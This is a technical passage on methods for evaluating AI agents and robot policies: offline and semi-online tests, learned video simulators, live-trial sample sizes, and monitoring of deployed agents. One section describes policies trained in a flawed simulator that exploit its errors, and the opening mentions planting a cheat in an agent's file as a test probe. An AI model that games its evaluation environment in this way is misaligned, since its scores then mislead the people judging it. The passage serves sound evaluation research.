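Planting a cheat in an agent's file adds one part of the loop to a test without running the rest. The table lists designs that add other parts, roughly from least to most expensive. This order suits robots and agents that serve real customers, but for a coding agent that works on a copy of a repository, a real run can cost less than a simulated one.

| Design | What it helps to estimate | Main cost | What it misses |
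|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs, several valid actions credited | How often the agent acts validly in recorded situations | Extra demonstrations or expert grading | Everything after the agent leaves the recorded paths |
| Semi-online test | The effect of the agent's own reasoning while it is right | Running the steps in order | The effect of the agent's own errors |
| Histories from the agent's own runs | Accuracy in the situations the agent reaches | Some closed-loop runs, plus grading | Situations that only a later version would reach |
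| Inserted errors and failures | The chance of recovery | An environment that a tester can alter | How often errors arise by themselves |
| Forks with controls | The effect of a change partway through a run | Restoring earlier states, plus duplicate runs | The effect of the same change from the start |
| Simulated users and learned simulators | The outcome of whole runs | Building and checking the simulator | Responses that the simulator gets wrong |
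| Live trials | The success rate under the conditions of the trial | Time, equipment, supervision and possible damage | Rare failures and later changes in use |

### Crediting several valid actions

*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an offline test of phone tasks that accepts more than one route. People carried out each task in several ways, and the researchers merged the recordings into a graph in which screens are nodes and actions are edges. An agent passes if its actions follow any path to the final screen. For the booking task, such a graph could contain routes that start with either the city or the date.

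Nine agents passed between 4% and 31% of these 119 offline tasks. On 130 other tasks in live apps, they passed between 34% and 76%. The offline tasks came from different apps, such as payment and ride-hailing services, so they may have been harder. Agents also get no credit for recovering by a route that nobody recorded in the graphs. The two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.45. The best agent offline, UI-Venus-1.5, came sixth on the live tasks.

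Offline tests take little compute and are repeatable. *Guides That Cause Actions* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores web agents on recorded steps in less than one GPU hour, and the same model always gets the same score. In the paper's preliminary live tests, one commercial agent's scores differed by up to 20 points between two installations of the same benchmark. That much noise would hide the effect of most changes in training.

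A repeatable score can still be wrong. Gan and colleagues used three AI models to check 465 steps, most of which had suspicious labels, and corrected 225 of the labels. The screenshots for 59% of all steps come from a later visit to the same address, so they may lack changes that earlier actions made to the page.

### Keeping the agent's own reasoning

An ordinary offline test leaves the agent's own reasoning out of its history. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* proposes semi-online evaluation, which restores some of it. Each step works as follows:

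1. The agent receives the recorded screen and the history so far, writes its reasoning and chooses an action.
2. If the action matches the record, the test adds the agent's own action and reasoning to the history.
3. If it doesn't match, the test counts an error and adds the recorded action instead, without the agent's reasoning.
4. In both cases, the agent then receives the next recorded screen.

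Suppose the booking agent types the city, as the recorded person did, and notes that its next step is to pick Friday. That note stays in its history. If the agent then picks Saturday, the test replaces that choice with the recorded one, Friday.

All eight models in the main comparison scored higher on this test than on the ordinary one, by 0.05 to 3.7 points. In another experiment with one agent, accuracy rose with the share of the history the agent had written itself, and recent steps mattered more than early ones.

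For the six phone agents discussed earlier, semi-online scores have a rank correlation of 0.77 with live success, compared with 0.66 for ordinary offline scores. The whole improvement comes from correcting the order of one pair. The ordinary test ranks Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which succeeds in 13% of live tasks, above Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which succeeds in 52%.

Rank correlation counts that mistake the same as one between two nearly equal agents. The mean maximum rank violation, which *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) uses to assess robot simulators, depends on the size of the mistake. For each agent, we find every other agent that the test ranks on the wrong side of it and take the largest difference in live success. We then average these differences over all the agents. The result is 14.2 points for the ordinary test and 1.9 for the semi-online one. This difference comes from a single pair of agents, so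 the semi-online test may not do as well with others.

The method uses only slightly more resources than an ordinary offline test, although the steps must run in order because each history depends on earlier answers. It doesn't measure recovery, because the agent's mistakes never enter its history. In the two-rate model, it gives a more realistic estimate of e0 but no estimate of e1.

### Adding the agent's errors

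To estimate e1, a tester needs histories that contain errors. The most realistic ones come from the agent's own runs. For agent B, whose e1 is 0.8, 1,000 steps would include about 48 that follow an error, enough to estimate e1 with a standard error of about 0.06. Experts must grade these steps. The tester can then reuse the histories to test an updated agent, sampling its next action many times from each one without running the environment again. The histories become less informative as the update changes which situations the agent reaches.

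When an agent rarely errs, inserting errors is faster than waiting for natural ones, as the calculations on probing showed, but the tester should compare the inserted errors with a few natural ones. Forks test narrower questions, such as what happens if a cheaper model takes over halfway through a run. About half of Gonuguntla's forks were controls, which roughly doubled the cost.

### Learned simulators for robots

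A simulator lets an agent act freely without touching the real environment. For coding and chat, a language model can play the user, as in *UserSWE*. For robots, researchers train video models, often called world models. Given recent images and the robot's next action, the video model generates the images that should follow. The policy uses those images to choose its next action, and the cycle repeats. A person or another AI model then judges whether the robot completed the task.

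*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) ran eight policies in such a simulator, starting from the same camera images as RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. The rank correlation between the simulated and real results was 0.970, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.99 by Fisher's approximation. The 4,186 simulated runs took 100 GPU hours. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real runs. At that rate, 4,186 real runs would take about 167 hours.

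*PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as a conventional physics simulator, with no estimate off by more than 7 points. These policies were easy to tell apart, with success rates from 29% to 85%. A second video model had a rank correlation of 0.90 but made its largest errors on the best policies. It underestimated the top three success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points, so it ranked the best policy below the other two. A tester who used it to find the best policy would have chosen the wrong one despite the high correlation.

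Agreement is much weaker for individual tasks. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models with RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, on 20 tasks. It calculated the correlation across five policies for each task, then averaged these correlations across tasks. *BWM* (2026) reports an earlier comparison that included three of the same video models and used five versions of one policy with different levels of ability.

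| Video model | Correlation reported in *BWM* | Average correlation within tasks, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.986 | 0.173 |
| BWM | 0.978 | 0.039 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.483 | −0.083 |

The best of the seven models reached 0.597. Random variation between runs can't explain such low figures, because rerunning RoboTwin itself gave 0.942. Differences in the policies and in how the researchers adapted the video models may explain part of the contrast, and averaging over tasks could explain more. If a simulator's errors were independent and 20 points on each task, its average over 20 tasks would be off by only about 4.5 points. It could rank policies well overall and still be unreliable for deciding which one to use for a particular task.

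The simulators were also poor at showing how policies fail. Zhang and colleagues labeled the stage at which each failed run went wrong, such as grasping or placing. Correlations between the simulated and reference frequencies of these failures ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, compared with 0.90 when RoboTwin was its own reference. In another test, they made small changes to scenes that sharply reduced success. When they turned a bottle by another 20 degrees, one policy's success fell from 100% to 0%. Two video models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. Overall, 95% of such comparisons understated the size of the change in success. They chose scenes where success changed a lot, which makes understatement more likely, but errors this large would still make a policy look far more robust than it is.

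*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) altered successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object early. Video models used as simulators often still showed the robot succeeding, including some that produced realistic pictures. One cause is that robot recordings mostly show successes, so the simulators' training data has the same coverage problem.

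Better training can bring predicted results closer to real ones. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, partly because it no longer predicted successes after failed grasps. *Physical Canvas* (2026) added supervision on the physical state of the scene and raised the average correlation with real outcomes on four tasks from 0.60 to 0.89. *PlayWorld* (2026), trained on robots' autonomous play, reached a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates. Ma and colleagues found that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run matters more for evaluation than realistic images do.

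Some studies give the simulator recorded actions, which tests its predictions but not how the policy responds to the generated images. In *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026), this method gave a rank correlation of only 0.53 across seven policies, and the simulator reproduced a third of the real successes.

### Agents that exploit or leave the simulator

A simulator that ranks existing policies correctly may misjudge new ones. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a new policy may reach unfamiliar states or exploit a flaw in the simulator. The risk is greatest when developers train a policy inside the simulator, because training rewards any behavior that succeeds there, even if it would fail in the real world.

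*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that an imperfect simulator will almost always misrank some policies. The proof concerns sets of policies that include every small variation on some policy. Unless all policies in such a set perform equally well in either the simulator or the real environment, the simulator must either rank every pair as the real environment does or reverse at least one pair. But the reversal may be tiny, and the reversed pair may not be among the few policies a tester wants to compare.

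For a fixed list of policies, a bound on the simulator's error is more useful. If every estimated success rate is within δ points of the true one, the simulator correctly orders any two policies whose true rates differ by more than 2δ. *PrimeSim*'s largest error was 7 points, so it correctly orders policies more than 14 points apart. But that error was measured on eight policies that researchers had already tested, and the error for a ninth could be larger. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) likewise finds that an inaccurate simulator can rank policies correctly, but its guarantees require checks on representative real runs and can't make up for situations missing from the data.

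Training in a flawed simulator can still improve a policy. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports that training inside seven learned simulators improved success on two tasks in a conventional simulator in every configuration tested. On a real robot that had to lift a bottle, policies trained in two of the learned simulators reached 25% and 30% of the task's stages, up from 10%. However, the results in the conventional simulator are the best that each policy reached during training, and a tester who had only the learned simulator might not have known when to stop.

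The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing simulators under optimization. A tester can train a policy to maximize its score in the simulator and also test it in the real environment. If the simulated score keeps rising while the real score falls, the simulator no longer reliably predicts how well that policy will perform in the real environment.

### Checking an offline score

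A small study can show a developer how far to trust any offline test. The developer should first write down what the loop includes (the model, prompt, tools, environment, users and maximum number of steps) and what the test needs to predict. That might be a success rate, a ranking or the direction of a change, and a test can predict one of these well and another badly.

The next step is to run a small set of agents on both the offline and the closed-loop test. These agents should be about as similar to one another as the ones the developer will later choose among, because including a very weak agent can make almost any test look good. Running the closed-loop test twice shows how much its noise limits its agreement with the offline test. If the two runs correlate at 0.94, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, even a perfect forecast of the true rates would correlate with a single run at only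 about √0.94, or 0.97.

The study should report the rank correlation with an interval. It should also report how much live success is lost by choosing the agent with the best offline score instead of the agent that does best live. For the six phone agents, the semi-online correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.97, so it is very weak evidence of any relationship. If the observed correlation were 0.8, the developer would need about 16 agents to put the lower end of the interval at 0.5.

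The loss from choosing an agent by its semi-online score is more encouraging. The agent with the best semi-online score succeeds on 65.9% of live tasks, 1.1 points below the best agent's 67.0%. Choosing at random would lose 15 points on average.

The same data are almost useless for predicting a success rate. A straight line fitted to the six agents predicts 52% for a new agent with an average semi-online score, but the 95% prediction interval runs from 9% to 95%.

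Finally, the developer should test the forecast on new agents, fixing the formula, the predicted results and the margin of error before running them. Smolyanskiy and Shock's best offline measure, for example, failed on new runs. The developer should also compare the forecast with a simple alternative, such as assuming that a new version will perform like the old one. A validated forecast can become unreliable if the tools or the website change, or if agents are trained on the offline test.

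### How many runs a comparison needs

Live trials avoid a simulator's errors, but they are noisy. Suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

runs of each agent. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Telling 70% from 50% takes about 91 runs each, while telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560.

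Testing each agent with 385 robot runs takes more than 15 hours of human work, at 2.4 minutes per run. Gao and colleagues add that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which it can't continue. Starting both agents from the same conditions reduces the number of runs needed. If their results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, 193 runs each are enough. Repeating a few tasks many times is less useful, because it reveals little about performance on other tasks.

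Testing ten agents at 385 runs each takes 3,850 runs. An offline screen can reduce this number by selecting which agents to run. Suppose one agent's true success rate is 60% and the other nine are at 50%, and that each agent's offline score, converted to the same scale, has an independent, normally distributed error. The table shows how often the best agent passes the screen.

| Agents kept | Closed-loop runs | Best agent kept, typical error of 5 points | Best agent kept, typical error of 10 points |
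|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,155 | 90% | 65% |
| 5 | 1,925 | 97% | 82% |
| 10 | 3,850 | 100% | 100% |

Keeping only three agents for the closed-loop test saves 70% of the runs. But if the offline score is typically off by 10 points, screening on it discards the best agent about a third of the time, and later runs can't correct that error. The closed-loop test can also pick the wrong finalist, and comparing several pairs at the same overall significance level takes more than 385 runs each.

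Screening by offline score can do worse in practice, because the errors in offline scores aren't always random. In Cowling's robot study, keeping the three policy lines with the lowest offline error would have discarded the most successful of the five. Among the four best agents in *UserSWE*, keeping the three that solved the most tasks on the first turn would have discarded GPT-6 Astra, which had solved one more task than any of the others by the eighth turn. But for the six phone agents, keeping the top two on either the offline or the semi-online test would have kept the best one.

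A developer who runs only the agents that pass the offline screen never learns how good the others were. Also running one or two rejected agents, chosen at random, would show over time if the screen is badly misleading. Their results also help estimate the correlation between offline scores and live performance, which tends to look weaker among the agents that passed because their offline scores are similar.

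### Monitoring agents already in use

*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) uses the term "closed-loop evaluation" differently, to mean monitoring a deployed agent and acting on the results. One loop corrects the evaluation itself, for example by changing a grading rule that two AI models apply differently, and the other uses the findings to improve the agent. A closed-loop test needs neither, because its loop is between the agent and its environment.

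Monitoring records how real users respond, which an offline test can't do. Ren and Ahn studied 8,537 turns from a business-analysis agent. Users repeated their request in the next message 51.5% of the time after a failed turn, compared with 12.6% after a successful one. Test designers could use such figures to make simulated users more realistic, but the figures are available only after release and describe the version already in use.

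Ren and Ahn also show how easily monitoring can raise false alarms. They split the users at random into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. Since both halves used the same agent, any apparent difference was a false alarm. A test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users contributed many similar turns. Treating each user as a unit and recalibrating the thresholds reduced this to 4.5%. Similarly, counting repeated runs of one task as independent would make a closed-loop test look too precise.

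Ren and Ahn added defects, such as blank answers, to the logs to see what their monitoring would catch. The monitoring had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 3.2 points in the failure rate, but repeated requests had to rise by 18.1 points for the same chance of detection. This check of a closed-loop evaluation method was an offline test, because the users' recorded messages stayed the same after each added defect, although real users would have reacted to a blank answer.
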